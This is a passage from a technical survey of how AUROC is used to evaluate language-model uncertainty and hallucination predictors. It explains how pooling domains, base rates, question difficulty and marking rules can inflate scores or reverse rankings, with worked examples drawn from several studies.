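| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The left column shows AUROCs for arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python when they were absent from training, and the right column shows AUROCs when they were present. The averages are 0.740 and 0.907. Because each AUROC covers a single task, the difference of 0.167 is a failure to transfer, although some of what failed to transfer may have been knowledge of which kinds of problem within a task are easy.

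AUROC on GSM8K rose by 0.128 when the head was trained on four tasks instead of one, even though GSM8K was absent from training in both columns. Training on more varied domains apparently produced a more general signal. Transfer also improved with the size of the language model.

The paper doesn't give a pooled AUROC, but one of its histograms combines the scores from the three tasks absent from training. The histogram doesn't show how much of the separation between right and wrong answers comes from differences between tasks. On LAMBADA, the head trained on trivia gave low scores throughout. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, which means the model answered many of these questions correctly despite the low scores. This downward shift doesn't affect the AUROC within LAMBADA, but it could lower a pooled AUROC.

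### Detectors trained on RAGTruth

In a 2025 preprint, the pooled and within-domain results differ so much that they change the interpretation of the transfer test. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues) tests detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from a supplied text. Human annotators marked an answer as a hallucination if it contained claims that the text did not support. The detectors therefore predict unsupported claims rather than wrong answers in general, but pooling domains creates the same statistical problem.

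RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-prose answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a simple rule, labelling every data-to-prose answer a hallucination and every other answer free of hallucination. This rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.732 for ReDeEP, a published detector that uses a model's attention and the changes its layers make.

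Within individual tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.395 for data-to-prose, 0.636 for questions and 0.577 for summaries. The test-set counts implied by the preprint's figures give a pair-weighted average of about 0.55, so differences in base rates between tasks add about 0.18 to the pooled AUROC. A linear probe on the hidden states also identified the data-to-prose task perfectly, probably because its prompts contain JSON data.

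Another detector, SAPLMA, is a small neural network that takes hidden states as input. Its AUROC was 0.749 when researchers trained and tested it on all three tasks together. The average was 0.561 when they trained and tested it on a single task, and 0.552 when they trained it on one task and tested it on another. These results fill three of the four cells and resemble those of the invented probe A. The average fell by only 0.009 on a new task because SAPLMA had little skill even on the task it was trained on.

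Dubanowska and colleagues also applied detectors trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. SAPLMA scored 0.552, ReDeEP 0.516, and three simpler classifiers between 0.485 and 0.514. They conclude that all the methods are close to random outside their training data.

The results for the simpler classifiers are weaker evidence than they look. In several places, their reported AUROC matches to four decimals their average recall over the two classes, which happens when researchers compute AUROC from yes/no predictions instead of scores. A classifier with a misplaced threshold may label nearly every answer in a new dataset a hallucination. Its yes/no predictions then have an AUROC near 0.50, even if its scores rank the answers well. The figures for SAPLMA and ReDeEP do not show this match.

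A further test of ReDeEP shows how pooling can make transfer look successful. ReDeEP needs no training on marked answers, but researchers tune its settings to a dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.754 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.723 with settings tuned on the Dolly dataset. The AUROC on Dolly fell from 0.622 with its own settings to 0.501 with those from RAGTruth.

The 0.723 is a pooled score on domains absent from training. The test pools RAGTruth's three tasks, on which this model's hallucination rates were 88%, 52% and 22%. Even with settings tuned on RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUROC within each task was only 0.51 to 0.60, so much of the apparent transfer probably comes from differences between the tasks.

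### New subjects and new answer formats

The preprint *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the answer format. It uses seven datasets in three formats: short answer (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Srey, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on another, in either the same format or a different one. The table shows average AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B.

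| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Differences between layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

All of these values are within-domain scores on absent domains, because each test set is a single dataset. The study also reports scores for domains present in training, but its table averages them over five models, so subtracting one set from the other would be misleading. Its charts for Qwen-3-8B alone show that scores are clearly lower on absent domains, especially when the format changes.

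Probes on attention and hidden states performed fairly well on new questions in a familiar format but much worse when the format changed. The performance of the probe in the last row hardly changed. That probe takes only three numbers as input. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A probe with thousands of inputs has many more ways to learn patterns specific to one format.

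An average over several transfers can also hide a signal. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders, even when they used the same single measure of the differences between layers. If one training set gave an AUROC of 0.75 and another gave 0.25, the average would be 0.50. The measure would be informative in both cases, but the second probe would have learned the wrong direction.

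They then tested claims from longer texts that Qwen-3-8B wrote about people, books, cities and other subjects. A probe trained on 256 marked claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on the biographies and averaged 0.62 over eight other sets. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires no training, scored 0.67 on the biographies and averaged 0.68 on the other sets. Entropy ranked the other claims about as well as the biographical ones, so the probe probably didn't do worse because those claims were harder. Someone with marked data only for biographies would do better to use the probe on biographies and entropy on everything else.

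### Other reasons for a drop

A drop in AUROC on held-out domains does not prove that the predictor had been using base rates, because a large drop can occur even when base rates are useless. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) show this for medical questions in a preprint, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions with one correct and one wrong answer, asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and trained probes on the hidden states to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Every test set was half correct and half wrong by design, so a predictor that used only the domain would have scored 0.50 on all of them. The probes judged supplied answers rather than the models' own, so this is not strictly a test of self-knowledge.

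On MedQA questions outside the training set, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.775. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 on average. Moving to the medical subjects in MMLU lowered it by 0.12, and moving to MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, lowered it by 0.21. The last two drops may be slightly too large because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same MedQA questions that gave the 0.775.

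Since base rates can't explain these drops, the researchers tested other causes. They rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA while keeping the answers fixed, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. Changes in specialty and writing style together could account for at most 0.15 of the 0.21 drop. By elimination, the researchers suspect the way MedMCQA's questions were constructed, especially the wrong answer choices, but they didn't test this directly.

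In studies of a model's own answers, changing the dataset often changes other things too. In *Auditing the Judge*, accepted for an IEEE conference, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained probes on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. They compared a GSM8K-trained probe with a MATH-trained probe on the same test questions, which keeps the difficulty of the test constant. If each dataset counts as a domain, this design also gives a within-domain result for both.

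The transferred probe's AUROC was lower in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.27. But the models also ran at lower numerical precision on MATH than on GSM8K, with twice the limit on reply length. Gulati and Wunder therefore attribute the drop to all three changes together, not to the dataset alone.

The standard for marking claims correct may also change between datasets. In Srey and colleagues' biography experiment, most of the probe's loss occurred without a change of subject. One of the eight other sets also consisted of biographies, and the AUROC fell from 0.78 on the first set to 0.65 on that one. The two sets cover different people, and their prompts differ slightly. A language model marked the claims in both sets, but it used reference texts only for the first. It accepted 33% of the claims in the first set and 67% in the second, and a probe that learned one standard of correctness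 may do worse under another.

Automatic marking can also be more accurate on one dataset than on another. Srey and colleagues checked ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, against a person's marks on 100 answers from each of three datasets. The two agreed on 95% of PopQA answers but only 55% of SciQ answers. A perfect self-knowledge predictor would appear to fail on SciQ if researchers marked the answers with ROUGE-L.

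Some domains are harder to rank than others. Mishra and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC of 0.86 in nephrology and 0.71 in rheumatology. A researcher who trained on other specialties and held out rheumatology could mistake that difference for a failure to transfer. Using the same test questions in both rows of the two-by-two design prevents this mistake. Matching the number of training questions removes the problem Wan and colleagues had with their smaller training sets.

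A predictor may pass a transfer test by using a shortcut that exists in both datasets. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025), a preprint, describes a detector of medical hallucinations that was trained on clinical trials. Its AUC was 0.95 on clinical trials and 0.96 on an unfamiliar set of synthetic texts about medical disorders. The preprint attributes this transfer to general statistical signs of hallucination. That may be right, but the detector could get the same result if false paragraphs in both datasets shared some feature of style.

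Gulati and Wunder's experiments include a shortcut that transfers between datasets. They trained a second predictor on seven surface features of each solution, such as its length and number of digits. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when it was moved between GSM8K and MATH. For Llama 3.1 8B, the surface predictor trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.771 on MATH, while the hidden-state probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.595. Harder problems may have longer solutions in both datasets. If so, counting characters and digits helps predict errors in either one without any access to the model's knowledge.

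## Dividing further, from domains to single questions

Gulati and Wunder's surface features, such as solution length, predicted errors within a single mathematics dataset. A predictor can therefore still raise its within-domain score by recognising hard questions. It can also do so by recognising subtopics, because a label such as "history" covers many of them. Suppose half of the 1,000 history questions in the running example are about the world wars, where the model gets 35% right, and half are about medieval charters, where it gets 5% right. The base rate for history is still 20%. A predictor that recognises only the subtopic has an AUROC of 0.73 within history, although it can't tell any two questions about charters apart.

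Scoring the two subtopics separately would lower its AUROC to 0.50. But the world wars include famous and obscure events, so a predictor could still raise its AUROC by recognising the famous ones. Researchers can keep dividing until each group is a single question that the model answers many times.

| Both answers come from the same | No longer raises AUROC | Can still raise AUROC |
|---|---|---|
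| Dataset | Differences between datasets in format, marking and average difficulty | Subject, subtopic, difficulty |
| Subject | Knowing that the model is weak in history | Subtopic, difficulty |
| Subtopic | Knowing that the model is weak on medieval charters | How well known the fact is, or how many steps the problem takes |
| Question | Anything a predictor can learn from the question alone | Signs of how this particular attempt is going |

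### How fine the labels should be

Even within a single dataset, a model's record on similar questions helps predict whether it will answer a new one correctly. *Confidence Comes from Experience*, a preprint by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), presents XCONF, a method that bases a model's confidence partly on its record on earlier questions. To find out which earlier questions to use, they scored each new question by the model's accuracy on a selection of old ones, without any information about the new answer. Random selection gave an AUROC of 0.494, choosing questions from the same subject gave 0.679, and choosing those with the most similar text gave 0.732. These are averages over six datasets and four models, with a separate AUROC for each dataset and model.

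Finer labels leave fewer pairs to compare. Dividing the 1,000 history questions into 100 subtopics, each with two correct and eight wrong answers, would reduce the number of pairs from 160,000 to 1,600.

Researchers can compare the AUROC computed with coarse labels to the AUROC computed with fine ones. If it falls sharply with the finer labels, the predictor was probably using the subtopic. If it stays the same, the predictor may still be using some other property of the questions that the labels don't capture.

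### Repeated answers to one question

If the model answers each question only once, a single question has no pairs of correct and wrong answers to compare. Researchers therefore have the model answer each question several times, with some randomness, and compute the within-question AUROC from the correct and wrong answers to that question.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in their preprint *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. A predictor scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0. Of the 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the predictor ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 pairs whose answers are to the same question. The AUROC is 0.9 for the 20 answers together and 0.5 for each question separately.

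They then measured the same difference in five language models. Each model answered every question 512 times, on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics contest and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond. One of their scores, the logit gap, is the difference between the log probabilities of the most likely and the 20th most likely next token, averaged over the answer. It is large when the model gives some tokens much higher probability than others. The table shows its AUROC on pairs within and across questions, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

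| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

On average, 99% of the pairs come from different questions, so the pooled AUROC is almost the same as the AUROC on those pairs. The larger Gemma model has a pooled AUROC of 0.763 but performs at chance within questions. Using the logit gap to pick the best of several answers from this model would probably help little. For every model and dataset, three other token-probability scores also did better across questions than within them.

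Some of this difference arises because a question that the model always or never gets right has no within-question pairs but contributes many easy cross-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues checked this with the C-index, which here measures whether questions with a higher average score also have a higher share of correct answers. For the logit gap, the C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The within-question AUROC, with every question weighted equally, was 0.615, and the interval for the remaining difference of 0.05 narrowly included zero.

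The two kinds of information also appear at different points in an answer. The first 1,000 tokens gave a C-index of 0.723, nearly as high as the whole answer's, while short openings were close to chance at telling correct from wrong answers to the same question. The within-question AUROC was highest, at 0.651, when the score used only the last 5% of the answer. Zhou and colleagues used the opening to decide how many answers to sample for each question and the ending to weight the answers' votes. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority of 256 answers, and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

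### How much the problem alone predicts

In the preprint *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut measured how high a pooled AUROC can get from differences between problems alone. He used 192,315 published answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 mathematics problems. He scored each answer by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score depended only on whether that attempt was correct.

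This score had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the question or the answer. Published probes on hidden states during reasoning have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Outside mathematics, the same score had an AUROC of 0.917 on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions, each with 256 answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If anything, the score's AUROCs understate how well the problem predicts whether an answer is correct, because leaving out an attempt's own mark lowers the AUROC, as in the earlier example with base rates.

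Nobody could use this score on a new problem, because it requires graded attempts at that problem. But a probe could get similar information by estimating the problem's difficulty from its text, so Bulut tested whether a published probe did this. He reconstructed the probe, which reads hidden states at the start of an answer and had a reported AUROC of 0.84. His data were 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, each with 256 answers by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller reasoning model.

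Four tokens into the answer, the reconstructed probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, measured on eight answers per problem. Within problems, its AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem figure uses all the answers to the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, and these problems supplied 94% of the wrong answers. Probes at nine later positions, up to token 512, also did no better than chance within problems.

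The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and stayed near 0.55 from token 32 onward. Bulut suggests that the early hidden states still retain some information from the problem text, which fades as the answer gets longer.

### A small signal within problems

A probe trained on many problems at once may learn the differences between problems and miss a weaker signal within them. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state, retrained the probe, and tested it on problems not used in training. The AUROC within problems was 0.490 at token 4 and 0.556 at token 32, where its interval lay above 0.50. At later positions it was between 0.52 and 0.54.

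*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a preprint on diffusion language models, also subtracts each problem's average and keeps all attempts at a problem in the same test fold. But it reports the best AUROC across the model's layers without checking the chosen layer on fresh data, which can inflate the result.

Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three problems had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at token 4, but they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first. The third problem's AUROC of 0.78 is less convincing, because when Bulut shuffled the marks, the highest AUROC among the 22 problems still reached 0.76 in some runs.

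In a separate experiment with two small models, he added 15 measures of the first 512 tokens to a baseline that used only information about the problem. The AUROC on held-out problems rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so the test could have missed a useful improvement.

Hidden states may still predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, since these results come from a limited test. The reconstruction covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model. Bulut read the hidden states from a copy of the model compressed to 4-bit precision, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. He tested only the first 512 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues found the clearest within-question signal near the end.

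### What repeated sampling cannot test

A predictor that uses only the question gives all answers to that question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. This applies to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe and to Kadavath and colleagues' "probability that I know" head. The within-question AUROC would still be 0.5 even if each score exactly matched how often the model answers that question correctly.

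Within-question AUROC also leaves out the clearest cases of knowledge and ignorance. If a model gives the right date for a treaty in all 512 attempts, there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a third of the model-question pairs had either all right or all wrong answers. On the remaining questions, success may depend on random sampling late in the answer, which can't be predicted from the question.

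Sampling answers to the same question repeatedly is a suitable way to test predictors used to choose among several answers or to stop a failing attempt early. A predictor meant to detect whether the model knows something needs a test that compares different questions.

### Matching questions on difficulty

Suppose two of three other models correctly date the Treaty of Utrecht, and two of the three correctly date the Treaty of Tordesillas. The tested model gets only the Utrecht date right. Both questions are about history and seem equally hard for other models, so a predictor that scores the Utrecht question higher may have detected something specific to the tested model.

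To build a test from such pairs, researchers ask several other models the questions and record the share that answer each one correctly. They group the questions by domain and by this share, compute the AUROC within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its number of pairs. A predictor that outputs only the share should have an AUROC of exactly 0.50. Researchers can check whether other clues from the question remain by scoring a question-only baseline on the same groups.

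*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a preprint on misleading cues in multiple-choice tests, measures difficulty in this way and leaves out the tested model. Including it would distort the comparison. If all four models were counted, then among questions that exactly two get right, only one of the other three is right when the tested model is right, and two are right when it is wrong. A predictor that gives higher scores to questions that more of the other models get right would therefore rank every wrong answer in this group above every correct one.

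Zhang and colleagues ran a matched test on nine datasets with four models, measuring difficulty for each model with the other three. On average, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence fell only from 0.765 to 0.736, and that of XCONF from 0.844 to 0.788. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.845 to 0.746 on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics and science problems, but barely changed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models stated their confidence after answering, so these results don't show how much the AUROC of a probe on the question alone would fall.

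They also matched difficulty within each dataset but not within each subject, so a model that is unusually good at law compared with the other three could still gain from recognising law questions.

Three other models also give only a rough measure of difficulty. Suppose a typical model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 60% chance of answering another. All three models will get the easier question right 73% of the time and the harder one 22% of the time, so both questions can end up in the top group. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the correlation between two models' marks on the same questions was only 0.40 to 0.52.

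More reference models would give a finer measure but also smaller groups. In the study of 33 models, dividing each of the six subject groups into four levels of difficulty would leave GPT-5.4 with fewer than seven mistakes per group on average.

### Matching away what the model knows

Matching on other models' success can also remove knowledge that the tested model shares with them. Suppose the tested model and another model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and on 80 of the 100 they are either both right or both wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found about this rate of agreement for factual questions.

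| | Other model correct | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model correct | 50 | 10 |
| Tested model wrong | 10 | 30 |

A predictor that outputs only the other model's mark has an AUROC of 0.79 for the tested model. Comparing only questions with the same mark lowers its AUROC to 0.50 and keeps 800 of the 2,400 pairs. The discarded pairs include every pairing of a question both models get right with one both get wrong.

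Many of the discarded pairs may reflect real knowledge. A model may recognise that it knows about Abraham Lincoln because he appeared often in its training text, and other models will know about him for the same reason. After matching, the Lincoln question is compared only with other questions that most models get right, so a model gets little credit for separating Lincoln from a person no model has heard of.

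Ashuach and colleagues tested probes only on questions where exactly one of two models was right. On factual questions, a probe on the tested model's own hidden states beat probes on other models by about 5%. This held for all three models and all three factual datasets. In mathematics, it had no advantage. AUROCs were much lower on these questions than on the full test sets. They trained the probes on all questions, because a probe on the other model trained only on these could have learned to predict that the tested model was wrong whenever the other model was right.

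Besides holding difficulty constant, this test penalizes a probe for learning what the other model knows. In the table, it compares the ten questions that only the tested model gets right with the ten that only the other model gets right. The other model's mark ranks all 100 of these pairs incorrectly, so a probe that had learned what that model knows would do worse than chance. Part of the 5% advantage may come from this penalty.

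Matching questions on the reference models' success removes more of what the tested model knows when the models were trained on similar text, because they then share more facts. In Zhang and colleagues' test, two of the four models were versions of Gemini, so each served as a reference for the other. The extreme case is to match questions on the tested model's own success rate. If it gets each of two questions right 60% of the time, only chance decides which one it gets right on a single attempt. Even a perfect question-only predictor would then have an expected AUROC of 0.50.

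## How the mix of domains changes which predictor ranks first

Researchers mostly compute AUROCs to compare predictors, and pooling can change which predictor ranks first because it raises some AUROCs more than others. In the science and history example, predictor X ignored the domain and had an AUROC of 0.60 both within each domain and pooled. Predictor Y had an AUROC of 0.50 within each domain but tended to score science above history, and its pooled AUROC was 0.70. Y therefore has the higher pooled AUROC, even though X is better in both domains.

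The difference comes from Y's offset, the amount by which its scores are higher in one domain than in the other. An offset doesn't affect rankings within a domain, because it shifts the scores of correct and wrong answers equally, but it can determine how most cross-domain pairs are ranked. Y ranks 84% of pairs correctly when the correct answer is about science and the wrong one is about history, compared with 60% for X. Y ranks only 16% correctly when the domains are reversed, but there are 16 times as many pairs of the first kind, so Y ranks first.

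Y's lead also depends on the mix, the share of questions from each domain. X has a pooled AUROC of 0.60 at any mix. If 5% of the questions are about science, most pairs compare two history answers, and Y's pooled AUROC is 0.55. At 20%, it is 0.65. Y leads when between about 11% and 89% of the questions are about science.

### A condition for two domains

Movahhedrad and colleagues give an exact condition for X to be at least as good as Y at every mix of two domains. Let *D<sub>gh</sub>* be X's AUROC minus Y's on pairs with a correct answer from domain *g* and a wrong answer from domain *h*. As before, *π* is the base rate and *q* is a domain's share of the questions. Define

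$$w_1=\pi_1(1-\pi_1)D_{11},\qquad w_2=\pi_2(1-\pi_2)D_{22}$$

$$c=\tfrac12\big[\pi_1(1-\pi_2)D_{12}+\pi_2(1-\pi_1)D_{21}\big]$$

The *w* terms measure X's advantage within each domain, and *c* measures its advantage on cross-domain pairs. X never falls behind if

$$w_1\ge 0,\qquad w_2\ge 0,\qquad c+\sqrt{w_1w_2}\ge 0$$

To see why, multiply X's pooled lead by *p*(1−*p*), which is always positive. By the pair decomposition, the result is

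$$q_1^2w_1+2q_1q_2c+q_2^2w_2=\big(q_1\sqrt{w_1}-q_2\sqrt{w_2}\big)^2+2q_1q_2\big(c+\sqrt{w_1w_2}\big)$$

At one mix the squared term is zero, so the sign of the last bracket determines which predictor leads. In the example, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are both 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016. The cross-domain term *c* is ½ × (0.64 × −0.24 + 0.04 × 0.44) = −0.068. The sum *c* + √(*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>) is −0.052, so the condition fails. The condition allows X a cross-domain disadvantage of at most 0.016, and its actual disadvantage is more than four times as large.

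With three domains, one score can beat another at every mix of two domains and still lose at a mix of all three. Movahhedrad and colleagues compare the score from their earlier construction, which is perfect within every domain but orders the domains arbitrarily, with a score whose AUROC is 0.708 at any mix. The first score wins at every mix of two domains because its AUROC is lowest at an equal mix, where it is 0.75. On an equal mix of three domains, its AUROC drops to 0.667 and it loses. They also prove that, as the number of domains grows, deciding exactly whether one score leads at every mix is computationally hard in general.

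A similar threshold applies when the groups are types of failure. The preprint *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies verifiers that check one of a task's two requirements. As a model learns to meet that requirement, a growing share of its failures come from missing the other one. In one experiment, 97% of the failures met the checked requirement. A verifier that checked it perfectly had a pooled AUROC of 0.515, below the 0.532 of an imperfect trained verifier.

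### Reversals among 35 predictors

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for reversals in data that the LM-Polygraph project released with its benchmark of uncertainty scores. The data contain 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B. Each answer is marked and has 35 uncertainty scores. The questions come from MMLU (5,700), CoQA (2,000 questions from conversations about short texts), GSM8K (1,319) and TriviaQA (2,000).

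The 35 scores give 595 pairs of predictors to compare. The researchers split the answers into a discovery half, where they searched for mixes that reverse a ranking, and a confirmation half, where they checked the results. All questions about the same CoQA story went into the same half.

On the confirmation half, the same predictor won all four tasks in 239 comparisons. In 66 of these (28%), some mix of the tasks put the other predictor ahead. On the discovery half, this happened in 62 of 238 comparisons. When the researchers applied the same 62 mixes to the confirmation half, the losing predictor was again ahead in 55.

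One of these comparisons is between sequence probability, the probability the model gives to its whole answer, and a score based on how much several sampled answers contradict each other. On the confirmation half, sequence probability has the higher AUROC on each of the four tasks, by at least 0.014, and on an equal mix of all four, by 0.080. But on an equal mix of just GSM8K and TriviaQA, its AUROC is lower by 0.079.

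Answer length is the likely cause of this reversal. Sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities, so a worked solution to a math problem gets a much lower score than a two-word trivia answer, even if the model has high confidence in both. Many correct GSM8K answers would then rank below wrong TriviaQA answers. Differences in base rates can't explain the reversal, because the model got 55% of those GSM8K questions and 57% of those TriviaQA questions right.

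Length may also matter in function calling, where a language model writes commands for other software. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four tasks that differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it must make. On every task, a score that averages uncertainty over all tokens beat both a score based on the single most uncertain token and one based on disagreement among sampled answers. When the four tasks were combined, the averaged score fell just behind both, at 0.71 against 0.72. The standard errors are about 0.03, so this reversal may be noise.

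Answer length shows the effect of pooling more clearly. Used alone as a score, length had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58 on the separate tasks and 0.61 on the combined set. Tasks that require several calls typically have longer answers, so length helps to identify the task.

### What happens after alignment

If offsets cause the reversals, removing the offsets should remove the reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues tested this by replacing each score with its percentile within its task, using percentiles from the discovery half. All 66 reversals on the confirmation half disappeared.

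Percentiles do not recover the within-domain AUROC, as the science and history example showed, but they do make comparisons safe. It follows from the preprint's proof that if a predictor's scores have the same distribution in every domain, its pooled AUROC is

$$\frac{\sum_g q_g\pi_g(1-\pi_g)A_g+V/2}{p(1-p)}$$

where *A<sub>g</sub>* is its AUROC within domain *g* and *V* is the variance of the base rates, with domains weighted by their shares of the questions. The term *V*/2 is the same for every predictor, so it cancels when we subtract one pooled AUROC from another. What remains is a weighted sum of the differences within domains, and a predictor that wins in every domain must also win the pooled comparison. After alignment, X has a pooled AUROC of 0.56 and Y has 0.50.

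Many rankings still depend on the mix after alignment. Of all 595 comparisons, 422 depended on the mix before alignment and 347 still did afterward, mostly because one predictor is better on some tasks and the other on the rest. Alignment also discards any correct information in the scores about which tasks are harder for the model.

### How often reversals would matter

Some of the mixes that reverse a ranking are unlikely in practice. For example, few systems receive only math problems and trivia questions in equal numbers. Requiring each task to supply at least 5% of the questions reduced the number of comparisons whose result depends on the mix from 419 to 350 on the discovery half.

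Smaller changes in the mix can reverse the ranking of some pairs. Starting from an equal mix of the four tasks, moving 13% of the questions to other tasks put sequence probability behind by 0.01 on the discovery half. On the confirmation half, it was still ahead by 0.007 at that mix, and the ranking reversed only when 17% of the questions were moved. The evidence that the ranking reverses is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact mix at which it does.

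A smaller test compared seven predictors on 1,715 answers by Qwen3-1.7B. In four of the 21 pairwise comparisons, the same predictor won in every task on the discovery half, and one of those four comparisons reversed on the confirmation half. Here alignment only reduced the deficit, from 0.037 to 0.026, though the 95% interval for the remaining deficit included zero.

Reversals were much rarer for images. Movahhedrad and colleagues took four confidence scores from one image classifier and tested how well they predicted its mistakes on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Comparing each pair of scores at three levels of severity gave 18 comparisons. When the corruptions were grouped into four families, the same score won in every family on the discovery images in 15 comparisons, and all 15 winners stayed ahead at every mix on the confirmation images.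 When the 15 corruption types were treated as separate groups, the same score won in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of those winners stayed ahead at every mix, one lost by at least 0.05 at some mix, and the calculation was inconclusive for the other three.

The classifier's error rate ranged from 25% to 93% across corruption types and severities, so large differences in accuracy do not by themselves make rankings unstable. All four image scores are computed from the same final classifier outputs, so they probably shift in similar ways when the corruption changes. The 35 language-model scores are more varied and include token probabilities, comparisons of sampled answers and measures of how unusual the hidden states are.

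### When marking errors depend on the domain

The way answers are marked can also create a reversal. Movahhedrad and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other definitions of correctness. One uses rules for each task, such as checking the final number in a math solution. The other uses AlignScore, a language model trained to judge whether two texts agree. Of the 62 reversals found in the discovery half, only 13 recur in the confirmation half under all three definitions.

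If the losing predictor must also keep its lead in all four tasks, 40 of the 62 reversals remain with the released marks, nine with the task rules and none with AlignScore.

The table shows four of the five largest discovery reversals that the researchers selected as examples, evaluated on the confirmation half. In the fifth, the first predictor no longer won every task. With the released marks, the first predictor wins all four tasks. A negative number means it loses at the given mix.

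| First predictor and its rival | Mix | Released marks | Task rules | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, unusual hidden states | MMLU and CoQA | −0.123 | +0.216 | +0.307 |
| Word overlap of samples, entropy of samples | CoQA and GSM8K | −0.102 | +0.096 | +0.144 |
| Sequence probability, contradiction among samples | GSM8K and TriviaQA | −0.079 | −0.076 | −0.047 |
| Claim-conditioned probability, contradiction among samples | GSM8K and TriviaQA | −0.061 | −0.055 | −0.050 |

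Of the four mixes, only the two that include CoQA change sign. In the released marks, a CoQA answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a single stored answer, including capitals and punctuation. The task rule accepts an answer that shares enough words with the stored one. It changes 676 of the 2,000 CoQA marks, compared with seven of the 5,700 MMLU marks.

An exact match normally passes the looser rule too, so nearly all the changes are from wrong to correct. This raises the model's accuracy on CoQA from 37% to about 71%, while its accuracy on the other three tasks stays near 55%, so CoQA goes from the hardest task to the easiest. A predictor that gave every CoQA answer the same score and every MMLU answer a single lower score would have an AUROC of 0.41 on an equal mix of the two with the released marks and 0.59 with the task rules.

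Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, a paper from the ACL conference, explain which marking errors can change a ranking. Let *a* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the predictor's score once we know whether the answer is really correct, their formula simplifies to

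$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(a+b-1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. Both are too low, but the better predictor still ranks first.

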